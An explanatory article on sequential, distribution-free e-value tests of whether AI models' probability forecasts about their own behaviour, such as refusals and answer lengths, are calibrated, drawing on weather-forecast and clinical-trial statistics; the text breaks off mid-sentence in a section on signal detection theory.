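# Sequential, distribution-free tests of AI systems' predictions about their own behaviour

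## What it means for an AI system to forecast itself, and how a forecast is tested

A self-forecast is a probability, or a probability distribution, that an AI system states for its own future behaviour. Chatbots and AI agents run on language models, which are programs trained to produce text. A tester can ask such a model how likely it is to refuse a certain request, call a search tool, finish a programming task or reply in a given style, then set the task and compare the forecast with what happens. Much of the statistics for this comparison comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters compare probabilities with outcomes every day, and from clinical trials, where statisticians worked out what goes wrong when people keep checking results as they arrive. Newer methods treat a test as a series of bets, which lets the tester check the results after every outcome and stop at any time. No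 published study appears to have run these newer tests on a model's forecasts of itself, so the refusal figures used here to explain them are illustrations rather than measurements.

The basic procedure uses two conversations. In one, the tester shows the model a request and asks how likely it would be to refuse that request from a user. In the other, a fresh context with no record of the forecast, the tester sends the request itself. A human reader, a fixed rule or a second model then classifies the reply as a refusal or not, and the tester stores the forecast and the outcome as a pair.

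The fresh context matters because a model that can see its own forecast may act to match it, and the tester would then be measuring consistency instead of foresight. Everything else, including the instructions, tools and sampling settings, should match the situation the forecast describes. Sampling settings matter because models usually pick their words partly at random and may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. The forecast question also has to define the behaviour as the grader does. Suppose a model forecasts a 10% chance of refusal and refuses 10% of the time, but the grader mistakes one in twenty of the helpful answers for a refusal. The recorded refusal rate will be 14.5%, and the accurate forecast will look wrong.

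Self-forecasts come in several forms:

- A probability for a yes/no event: a 70% chance of refusing to explain how to pick a lock.
- A choice among categories: of a search tool, a calculator and a code runner, the model names the search tool as the one it will call first.
- A number with a distribution: a reply of about 400 words, with a 90% chance of between 250 and 700.
- A rate over many cases: refusal of 12% of a set of 500 requests.

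The form of a forecast determines how much a tester learns from each outcome. If a system picks a category without giving a probability, the tester can only count how often it is right. A forecast of a rate over 500 requests gives the tester only one outcome. Numerical forecasts can be tested with the probability integral transform, which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value. Yes/no probabilities are the simplest to test and make the ideas below easiest to see.

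### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a model should refuse about 70% of the requests to which it gives a 70% chance of refusal. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, call this a minimal requirement for a useful forecast. It is minimal because a forecaster can meet it without giving any information about individual cases. The other half of forecast quality is discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate cases where the behaviour occurs from those where it does not. To illustrate the difference, we can compare two forecasters on four kinds of request, with a hundred requests of each kind.

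| Request | Refusals out of 100 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write malware | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| Forge a prescription | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| Suggest a recipe | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Write a poem | 0 | 50% | 10% |

Forecaster A is calibrated, since the model refuses exactly half of the 400 requests that got a forecast of 50%, but A has no discrimination. Forecaster B has perfect discrimination, since it gives every refused request a higher probability of refusal than every answered one. But B is poorly calibrated, because the model refuses every request with a 30% forecast and none with a 10% forecast.

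The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Lower is better. Forecaster A is off by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25. Forecaster B is off by 0.7 on half the requests and by 0.1 on the other half, so its score is the average of 0.49 and 0.01. This is also 0.25, even though the two forecasters have opposite faults. Arnold and colleagues point out that squared error in general reflects both calibration and sharpness, where sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1. Sharpness is not quite the same as discrimination, because it depends only on the forecasts. A model that gave 1% and 99% at random would be very sharp but would not discriminate between requests it refuses and requests it doesn't.

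Expected calibration error looks at calibration only. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Forecaster A gets a perfect 0 and Forecaster B gets 0.4. The choice of bins can change the answer, which is a known weakness of binned methods. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a standard check on medical prediction models, also sorts forecasts into bins. When Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, different natural binnings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for a single prediction method. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test is true.)

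Both scores only describe the results, so they cannot distinguish a bad forecaster from an unlucky one. If a model forecasts a 50% chance of refusing each of twenty requests, and that is the true probability, the observed frequency will still miss 50% by ten points or more about half the time. The tester needs a statistical test to decide whether a gap is larger than luck would produce.

### What repeated checking does to an ordinary test

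A statistical test looks for evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is the claim that the forecasts are calibrated. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance, analyses the results once, and has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the claim is true. Evaluators of AI systems have good reason to check results as they arrive instead, because runs cost money, results come in over days, and they may want to stop early if a forecaster looks hopeless after fifty cases.

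Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the false-alarm rate for a researcher who tests at the 5% level at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result. The rate is 14% with 5 looks, 19% with 10, and 37% with 100. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, trace the figure for five looks to a 1969 paper by Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe. The numbers assume normally distributed data, though Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds. The rates would be higher if the looks were independent (23% for five), but each look includes all the data from earlier ones.

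Many researchers decide whether to collect more data after checking if their results are significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this.

The classical fix is to use a stricter significance level at each look. For ten looks, Pocock recommends about 1% instead of 5%, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. However, the tester must set the number of looks beforehand, and a person watching a live system does not know that number. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. If she tests then, her p-value is invalid because she chose when to test based on the data. If she waits, a later bias in the other direction may cancel the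 first, and the model may look fine over the full year.

### The e-value as a bet

Alternatively, the tester can bet against the forecasts at the odds they imply. Ramdas and colleagues describe this as a game with three players. A Forecaster announces probabilities, a Skeptic buys a payoff at the price that is fair under those probabilities, and Reality determines the outcome. If the probabilities are right, the Skeptic can't expect to make money with any strategy, so a large gain is reason to doubt them.

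Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of refusal and the tester, who suspects that it refuses more often, bets using a probability of 80%. The tester starts with 1 unit of play money. Each outcome multiplies this capital by the tester's probability for what happened divided by the model's, so a refusal multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a compliant answer by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the chance of refusal is in fact 50%, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. The multiplier is therefore an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

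The tester stakes the whole capital again on the next request, so the multipliers compound. Six refusals in a row bring the capital to 16.8, and a seventh brings it to 26.8. A compliant answer would then cut it to 10.7, and two more refusals would raise it to 27.5. Statisticians call this running product a test martingale. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, offers a rough scale for interpreting its size, on which multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive.

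A bolder tester could bet everything on refusal. Seven refusals would then bring the tester's capital to 128 instead of 26.8, but a single compliant answer would reduce it to zero, and no later evidence could make it grow again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and rule it out. The tester must also choose each bet, such as 80% on refusal, before seeing the reply.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true, a test martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. To prove this, suppose the tester stops as soon as the capital reaches c, or after n outcomes if it hasn't reached c by then. Every bet is fair under the null hypothesis, and the decision to stop uses only outcomes already seen, so the expected final capital is still 1. The final capital is never negative, and it is at least c whenever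 the capital reaches c, so its expected value is at least c times the probability of reaching c. That probability is therefore at most 1/c. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it holds for a run of any length. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the tester rejects the null hypothesis when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5% and 100 for 1%. The capital after the seven refusals exceeds the first threshold.

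The middle step of the proof is the optional stopping theorem. A gambler in a fair game cannot gain an edge by choosing when to stop, provided the gambler cannot see the future or run into debt. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, point out that because the capital never goes below zero, the theorem holds for any stopping rule. The tester may check after every reply, stop at any point, or continue for another month because the result looks promising, and the promised false-alarm rate still holds. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a version for software already in use, with "the deployed classifier has calibrated predictions" as the null hypothesis. A model that forecasts its own refusals is much like that classifier.

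Once the capital has passed 20, the rejection stands even if the capital later falls, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest point of the whole run. But that highest point is not an e-value, as Ramdas and colleagues note, so a tester whose capital rose to 27 and then sank to 3 should not keep quoting 27 as the strength of the evidence. The threshold is also a little stricter than it needs to be. In the refusal game, the capital jumps over 20 instead of landing on it, and always lands below 32, so the true false-alarm rate of an endless run is between 3.1% and 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses the further slack in Ville's inequality when a run has a fixed end.

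A test that allows the tester to check results as they arrive does not necessarily need more data. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of either mistake. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that rejects fairness when the capital reaches 20, and stops without rejecting when it falls to 0.05, takes about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is not. The comparison favours the sequential test somewhat, because the tester knows exactly which alternative to bet on. In simulations without that knowledge, Henzi and colleagues found that their e-value test of calibration detected errors less often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test did.

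The guarantee also holds when the tester has a stake in the result. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study a regulator that rewards a drug company according to trial results while the company chooses when to stop the trial. They prove that, when the regulator pays the reward at the end, a company with an ineffective drug cannot expect to profit under any stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the cost of entry is an e-value at every possible stopping time. But a developer testing its own model may instead benefit if the test raises no alarm, and it can stop while the capital is still low. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because it only limits false alarms.

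### What distribution-free means here

A distribution-free test is valid without assuming a particular family of distributions for the data. For yes/no forecasts, Henzi and colleagues use the null hypothesis E(Y | P) = P, where P is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. This means that among cases with a given forecast, the event happens with that probability. The hypothesis constrains the outcomes given the forecasts, but not the forecasts themselves. The tester therefore doesn't need to know what proportion of requests are harmless or alarming, because the fair price of each bet depends only on the probability the model has just stated. In Shafer's example, a skeptic can bet against a weather forecaster even if the forecaster decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature.

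One limit on this freedom bears directly on self-forecasts. If the tester draws requests independently from some pool, the condition above is enough. If the outcomes of successive requests are linked, the null hypothesis has to be stronger, and each forecast must also be right given all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. For example, suppose a model is given ten rewordings of one borderline request. It gives each a 50% chance of refusal, then refuses all ten or none, depending on the topic. Over many such batches its forecasts are calibrated, yet a tester who bets on 80% will pass the threshold of 20 in every batch of refusals, which is about half of all batches. Under the stronger hypothesis these rejections are correct, because 50% was the wrong forecast after a few refusals. But a model that makes every forecast in a new conversation has no record of those refusals and could not have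 corrected itself. To test calibration over a pool of requests, a tester should sample them independently or treat each batch of rewordings as a single case.

The tester's information matters in a similar way. The bet may depend on the forecast and on the record so far. If it also depends on the text of the request, the null hypothesis must hold given that text too, which is a much harder standard. Forecaster A in the table is calibrated, but it would fail this standard at once because it lacks discrimination. A tester who reads the requests, and bets high on malware and low on recipes, would nearly double the capital with each bet. So a tester should declare in advance what information the bets may use.

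Capital that stays below 20 does not show that the forecasts are calibrated. Henzi and colleagues show that a single bet gains on average only if it lies on the same side of the forecast as the truth. If the model in the example refuses only 20% of the time, its forecast of 50% is badly wrong, but a tester who bets on 80% loses about a third of the capital per round on average and is very unlikely to detect the error. Even a bet on the correct side may fail. If the model refuses 65 requests out of 100, the bet on 80% leaves the tester with a capital of 0.22 and no evidence of miscalibration, while a bet on 65% would have produced a capital of about 97 from the same replies, which is strong evidence.

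A tester can cover errors in both directions by betting half the capital on 80% and half on 20%. The capital then passes 20 after eight refusals in a row, only one more than before. Some errors will still be too small to detect with the chosen bets or sample. In the tests that Ramdas and colleagues describe, the tester either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps going, but never accepts it. To show that a model's forecasts are close to right, the tester therefore has to start from the null hypothesis that they are off by more than some stated margin, and reject it.

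## Numerical forecasts: the calibration test built for weather prediction

A forecast of a number can go wrong in more ways than a forecast of a refusal. If a model forecasts the length of its next answer, the answer may be longer or shorter than expected, and the range the model gave may be too narrow or too wide. Arnold and colleagues designed their test for weather forecasters, who face the same problem with temperature and rainfall. The test converts each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers follow a known distribution, and the test bets against that distribution.

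### The probability integral transform

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that its answer will have 340 words or fewer, and the answer has exactly 340 words. The probability integral transform (PIT) of this outcome is 0.3. The PIT is defined as Z = F(Y), where Y is the outcome and F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than y. If the forecasts are calibrated, 30% of outcomes have a PIT of 0.3 or less, 80% have a PIT of 0.8 or less, and so on, so the PIT values are uniformly distributed whatever the distribution of the lengths. A tester can therefore put the PIT values for a two-line reply and a long essay in one histogram, even though their forecasts are very different.

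Counts need an extra step. Suppose a model forecasts that it will call a search tool zero times with probability 20%, once with 50% and twice with 30%. F(Y) can then only be 0.2, 0.7 or 1, so it isn't uniform even if the forecast is right. The tester therefore draws a random number from the interval for the observed outcome: 0 to 0.2 for no calls, 0.2 to 0.7 for one call and 0.7 to 1 for two. This number is Z = F(Y−) + V(F(Y) − F(Y−)), where F(Y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome below Y and V is a random number between 0 and 1. This randomised PIT is uniform for a calibrated forecast, but two testers with the same record will get slightly different results.

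The shape of the histogram indicates the type of error. If a model's answers are longer than it forecasts, the PIT values pile up near 1. If its ranges are too narrow, outcomes often land near or beyond either end, and the histogram forms a U. Ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, explain that weather services use these histograms widely because they can be read this way. The shape can mislead, though, because a model that overestimates length on some prompts and underestimates it on others can also produce a U.

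### Betting on the shape

To bet against a uniform distribution, the tester picks some other probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 and evaluates it at the next PIT value. Every density has a total area of 1, so if the PIT is uniform, the expected result is exactly 1, and the result is an e-value. Arnold and colleagues use the beta densities,

f(z) = z^(α−1) (1−z)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area 1. The two parameters are enough to produce all the common histogram shapes, as these examples for answer lengths show:

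| Histogram | Error | α, β | e-value if the next PIT is 0.5 | e-value if it is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to the right | Answers longer than forecast | 2, 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Falls to the right | Answers shorter than forecast | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| U | Overconfidence (ranges too narrow) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| Hump | Underconfidence (ranges too wide) | 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0.29 |

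A tester rarely knows in advance which row applies. With both parameters free, the bet that grows fastest in the worst case is the constant 1, which means not betting, so Arnold and colleagues learn the bet from the record instead. After each outcome, they fit α and β to all the PIT values so far by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make those values most probable. They then multiply the capital by the fitted density at the next PIT value and refit with that value included. Each bet depends only on earlier values, so the threshold of 20 from the refusal game applies here too.

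Suppose the fit after thirty answers is α = 2 and β = 1, and the next three PIT values are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95. If we ignore the small changes from refitting, the multipliers are 1.8, 1.4 and 1.9, and the capital grows by a factor of 4.8.

A fit to two or three values is unstable, so Arnold and colleagues set the first ten e-values to 1 and start betting at the eleventh. They also skip any PIT value of exactly 0 or 1, which would break the fit and could send the capital to zero or infinity. They argue that a few such values, usually due to rounding, make little difference, and that if there are many, the forecasts are obviously wrong without a test. This rule suits weather data better than self-forecasts. If a model gives zero probability to an answer above 500 words and then writes 800, the PIT is 1, and skipping it discards the strongest evidence in the record. A tester could prevent this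 by requiring every forecast to leave some probability beyond its outermost numbers.

The alternative to the beta family is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at each earlier PIT value and adds up the bumps. It can take any shape, but it may be zero where there are no earlier values, and a single outcome there would reduce the capital to zero. Arnold and colleagues therefore mix the e-value with 1, replacing E at step t with 1/t + (1 − 1/t)E. This keeps a fraction 1/t of the capital out of the bet, or 5% at the twentieth outcome.

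### How large an error the test can find

Arnold and colleagues used simulations to measure the tests' power, meaning how often they detect a real error. The outcomes came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. The forecasts were also normal, but their mean and spread were each off by up to 0.5 in either direction. For each combination of mean and spread, the researchers simulated 360 outcomes 5,000 times and counted rejections at the 5% level. They compared the e-values with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample check of whether data follow a given distribution.

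The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, while both the beta and the kernel e-values were better at detecting a wrong spread. Beta e-values generally beat kernel ones, though the gap narrowed in larger samples. In these comparisons, the e-value tests could stop as soon as their capital reached 20. When judged only on their capital after all 360 outcomes, they rejected less often than the classical tests.

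If the forecast mean is off by ε standard deviations and the spread is right, a tester who knows this and bets accordingly increases the logarithm of the capital by ε²/2 per outcome on average. The capital then reaches 20 after about 24 outcomes if ε is 0.5, and after about 600 if ε is 0.1. A tester who must learn the bet from the data will need more outcomes. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect a model whose forecasts of its answer lengths are badly off, but probably not one whose forecasts are slightly off.

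### Five years of German weather

The simulated errors never changed, which suits a fixed-sample test. Arnold and colleagues also applied the kernel e-values to real forecasts for 22 German weather stations and found that the errors changed over time. They tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation, made one, two and three days ahead, from January 2009 to March 2014. The forecasts started from 50 runs of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' weather model, each with slightly different starting conditions. The researchers corrected this output with statistical models fitted to data from 2002 to 2008. They used the first 366 days of the test period to estimate the PIT density before they began betting.

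The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin show the advantage of continuous testing most clearly. Over the whole period the PIT histogram looks nearly flat, and the final capital is close to zero, so a single check at the end would have found nothing wrong. But at the end of 2011 the capital was above 10 million, a level that calibrated forecasts would reach with a probability of at most one in 10 million. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011. The opposite biases cancelled out in the histogram, and bets based on the first half lost nearly all of that capital in the second.

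On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than forecast, but only from January to June, so the capital grew in the first half of each year and stalled in the second. The researchers had fitted separate corrections for April to September and October to March, so each correction covered some months with this bias and some without it. In Mannheim, by contrast, the two-day precipitation forecasts were overconfident throughout, and the capital climbed steadily to about 100,000.

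Tests of the uncorrected output also gave much faster results. For one-day forecasts, the best-performing method needed between 10 and 69 days of betting for its capital to pass 100 million, depending on the station and variable. The errors were large, and the tester already had a year of earlier outcomes to learn from. A tester of AI models could get a similar head start from a pilot run.

### Forecasts of answer length

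Forecasting answer length is a natural first use for the test, because length can be measured without grading the answer. The forecast has to be a distribution, since answers to the same prompt vary in length. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The lengths were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long answers were much more common than under a bell curve. On average across prompts, the 90th percentile of length was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times.

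They explain the long tail by how answers end. A model stops when it randomly picks a special end marker, and some continuations, such as an unfinished data structure with an open bracket, make that very unlikely for a long stretch. The best-fitting curve was a log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, a bell shape with heavy tails. It passed a goodness-of-fit check for 93% of prompts, compared with 60% for the more familiar log-normal. The check was lenient because they fitted each curve to the same 100 lengths they tested it against.

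Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, found a narrower spread in two small open models from 2024. Answers to a given prompt typically differed from the median length by 12% to 18%, depending on the model and the type of task. For six prompts they chose to illustrate unusually long answers, the longest of 100 answers was two to four times the median. A good forecast should therefore leave room for long answers according to the model and the prompt.

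The test still works when outcomes have a heavy tail, because the PIT depends only on where an outcome falls in its forecast distribution, not on how many words the forecast missed by. But a forecaster can easily underestimate such a tail. Suppose a model forecasts a median of 400 words and a 5% chance of more than 700. If the prompt had the average tail that Zheng and colleagues measured, one answer in ten would exceed 1,850 words.

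Models carry information about the length of an answer while they write it. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates this from a model's internal activations. On ordinary-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a model that drafts every position of its answer at once and then refines the draft in steps. The probability it gives to blank padding at position 55, for example, can serve as its probability that the answer will end by then. The probabilities for all positions form a complete forecast distribution, from which a tester could calculate a PIT directly. But the model then writes its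 answer into the space it has set aside, so the forecast and the outcome are not separate in the way they would be if each came from a fresh context.

The evidence so far on whether models can state what they will do is discouraging. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let eight models inspect the code for each of 500 programming tasks, then asked them to estimate how many tokens they would use. The correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model tended to underestimate. The prompt included a worked example with its own token counts, which might have pulled the estimates down, but removing it made the underestimation worse in the two models that still followed the instructions. A PIT test cannot be applied to these results because the models gave single numbers rather than distributions.

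In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared their forecasting program with agents' own forecasts, in which the agents stated the 5th and 95th percentiles of their token use. Actual use should have fallen between the two 90% of the time, but it did so 52.7% of the time for forecasts made before the task began and 73% to 77% of the time for forecasts made during it. Nearly half the PIT values from the early forecasts were therefore below 0.05 or above 0.95, where a tenth should be. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many were at each end, but the underestimation that Bai and colleagues found suggests that most were near 1.

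They did not test these forecasts sequentially, but their figures give an idea of how long a test would take. A tester who bets that 52.7% of outcomes will fall inside the 90% range multiplies the capital by 0.527/0.9 = 0.59 for each outcome inside it and by 0.473/0.1 = 4.73 for each outcome outside. At the average rate of growth, the capital would reach 20 after about seven tasks. For the forecasts with 77% coverage, the matching bet would need about 42 tasks. Both numbers are optimistic because the bets are based on the observed coverage, which a tester would not know in advance. They also assume separate tasks, whereas the published coverage figures come from repeated runs of the same tasks.

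### Ten answers and three quantiles

A model can state a few quantiles more easily than a whole distribution. Suppose it gives its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for an answer, and the answer is longer than the 95% quantile. The exact PIT is unknown, but it must lie between 0.95 and 1. Arnold and colleagues work with both ends of this interval, which they call the quantile PIT. (The lower end is their "upper quantile PIT" and the upper end their "lower" one, after the functions that define them.)

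Their definition of calibration sets a one-sided condition for each end. The lower ends must not be systematically higher than uniform values, a condition that fails if answers are too often longer than the stated quantiles. The upper ends must not be systematically lower, which fails if answers are too often shorter. Arnold and colleagues prove that a bet against the condition on lower ends is valid only if its multiplier never decreases as the PIT rises, and that a bet against the condition on upper ends is valid only if its multiplier never increases.

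In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tester splits the capital equally between two such bets. The "too long" bet multiplies the stake by 6 if the answer exceeds the 95% quantile, by 1 if it lies between the median and the 95% quantile, and by 0.5 if it is below the median. If the quantiles are correct, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The "too short" bet is the mirror image. The table shows what one unit placed on each bet would become. The tester's capital is the average of the two values.

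| Answer | Stated quantiles (words) | Actual length | "Too long" bet | "Too short" bet | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250, 400, 700 | 520 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 80, 150, 300 | 410 | 6 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 300, 500, 900 | 460 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 40, 90, 200 | 130 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 150, 300, 600 | 880 | 18 | 0.06 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 200, 350, 650 | 610 | 18 | 0.03 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 100, 200, 400 | 170 | 9 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
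| 8 | 400, 700, 1,200 | 1,900 | 54 | 0.02 | 27.0 |
| 9 | 60, 120, 250 | 240 | 54 | 0.01 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 250, 450, 800 | 700 | 54 | <0.01 | 27.0 |

The capital passes 20 at the eighth answer, so the tester can reject calibration at that point. Three of the ten answers exceeded a length that only one in twenty should exceed.

Arnold and colleagues' procedure would have found nothing in this record, because it does not bet on the first ten outcomes. With so little data, the tester has to choose the bets beforehand, perhaps using results like those of Ouyang and colleagues. Arnold and colleagues' procedure also averages the two multipliers at every step instead of keeping separate accounts. With the fixed bets used here, averaging would give a multiplier of 3.25 for any answer outside the outer quantiles and 0.75 for any inside, leaving a final capital of only 4.6. Separate accounts do better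 when all the errors go in one direction, as they do here, while averaging at every step is better suited to errors in both directions.

### Sampling the model instead of asking it

The tester can also build a forecast by running the model several times on the same prompt, instead of asking the model for one. Weather services call such a set of runs an ensemble. With an ensemble of 19 answers, a twentieth answer has a length rank from 1 (shortest) to 20 (longest), and the tester breaks ties at random. If the new answer is interchangeable with the others, each rank has a probability of 5%. The e-value is 20 times the probability the tester gave the observed rank, so a tester who put 20% on rank 20 multiplies the capital by 4 if that rank occurs.

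Arnold and colleagues chose these probabilities by fitting a beta-binomial distribution, the discrete counterpart of the beta distribution, to the earlier ranks. In simulations with ensembles of 20 and 360 outcomes, this method detected errors more often than the standard chi-square test. Betting on the past frequency of each rank did poorly because the tester had to estimate 21 separate probabilities.

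The tester should draw a new ensemble for every outcome. If the tester reuses one set of 19 answers that happen to be short, every later answer will tend to rank high, and a tester who learns from past ranks will raise a false alarm. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, specify an independent comparison sample for each observation when they estimate PIT values from random draws. They study a different kind of shared data, in which nearly the same observations determine every prediction, and the resulting dependence makes ordinary tests reject too rarely rather than too often.

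Using a model's real answers as the ensemble doesn't test whether the model can predict itself. If all the answers come from the same model under the same conditions, the ranks are uniform by construction, so the test can only reveal that the conditions differ. For example, Wang and colleagues found that adding a fixed set of background instructions usually shortened one model's answers to programming prompts. If the tester collects the ensemble without these instructions and the outcomes with them, low ranks will be too common.

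A tester can build the ensemble for a self-prediction test by asking the model, in 19 separate conversations, how long its answer to a prompt would be. The tester then ranks the length of the real answer among the 19 guesses. This measures something slightly different from stated quantiles, because the guesses may all cluster around a typical length even if the model would give a wide range when asked for one. The histogram would then show a U shape or a slope, but the cause might be the question rather than the model's ability to predict its own answers.

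### Why a flat histogram is not enough

A model can pass a PIT test without telling prompts apart, like the forecaster who gives every request a 50% chance of refusal. If the tester draws the prompts independently, the model can pass by giving the overall distribution of its answer lengths as its forecast every time. This forecast is at least correct for someone who knows nothing about the prompt.

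PIT values can also be uniform when every forecast is wrong. Arnold and colleagues adapt an example called the unfocused forecaster. Each outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the previous outcome. The forecaster knows this, but each time forecasts an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1, depending on a coin toss.

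The PIT is still uniform, which can be shown by measuring outcomes from the true centre and writing Φ(y) for the true probability of an outcome of at most y. After an upward shift, the forecast probability is ½Φ(y) + ½Φ(y − 1). For any level z between 0 and 1, this forecast reaches z at some point a. The forecast after a downward shift is the same curve shifted 1 to the left, so it reaches z at a − 1. The PIT is therefore at most z with probability Φ(a) after an upward shift and Φ(a − 1) after a downward one. The average of the two is ½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1), which equals z by the definition of a. Errors in the centre would normally make the PIT histogram U-shaped, but the blended forecasts are also too wide, which exactly offsets this effect.

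The true chance of an outcome below the centre is always 50%, but the forecaster puts it at 33% after an upward shift and 67% after a downward one. The forecasts therefore fail autocalibration, a stronger requirement that the outcomes following a given forecast have the distribution it states. For yes/no outcomes, this is the condition E(Y | P) = P from the discussion of refusals. A self-forecasting model could show a similar fault if irrelevant wording in the question randomly pushed its length forecasts up or down.

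A tester who bases bets only on past PIT values cannot expect to make money against the unfocused forecaster, however long the test runs, but one who also looks at each forecast can. If this tester knows where the centre is and bets using the true 50% chance of an outcome below it, against the forecaster's 33% or 67%, the capital grows by about 6% per outcome and reaches 20 after about fifty outcomes. Arnold and colleagues leave the general test of autocalibration for numerical forecasts to future work, but a tester can check part of it by turning the forecasts into yes/no questions. For example, the tester can work out the probability that each forecast gives to an answer of more than 500 words and bet against these probabilities as in the refusal game.

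## Refusals: four models asked whether they would decline

The refusal game can use yes/no forecasts directly, without converting them into PIT values. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, collected several thousand such forecasts from four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The 300 requests covered ten topics, including weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech and fraud. Each topic had five levels of harm, from safe educational questions (level 1) to clearly harmful requests (level 5), with ten requests at level 3 ("borderline") and five at each of the other levels. Each request also had two paraphrases, so every model received 900 prompts except Llama, which received 1,070 because it had extra variants.

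Each model first saw a prompt, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. It then received the same prompt in a fresh context. An automated classifier labelled each reply as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the main analysis counts both kinds of refusal as refusals. Gondil checked 100 labels by hand and found full agreement on clearly safe requests, but did not formally check the borderline ones.

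| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c | Calibration error | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Share of predictions at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

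### Sensitivity and bias

The columns for d′ and c come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer can tell two situations apart from how readily the observer says "yes". The hit rate H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate F is the share of answered prompts for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Then

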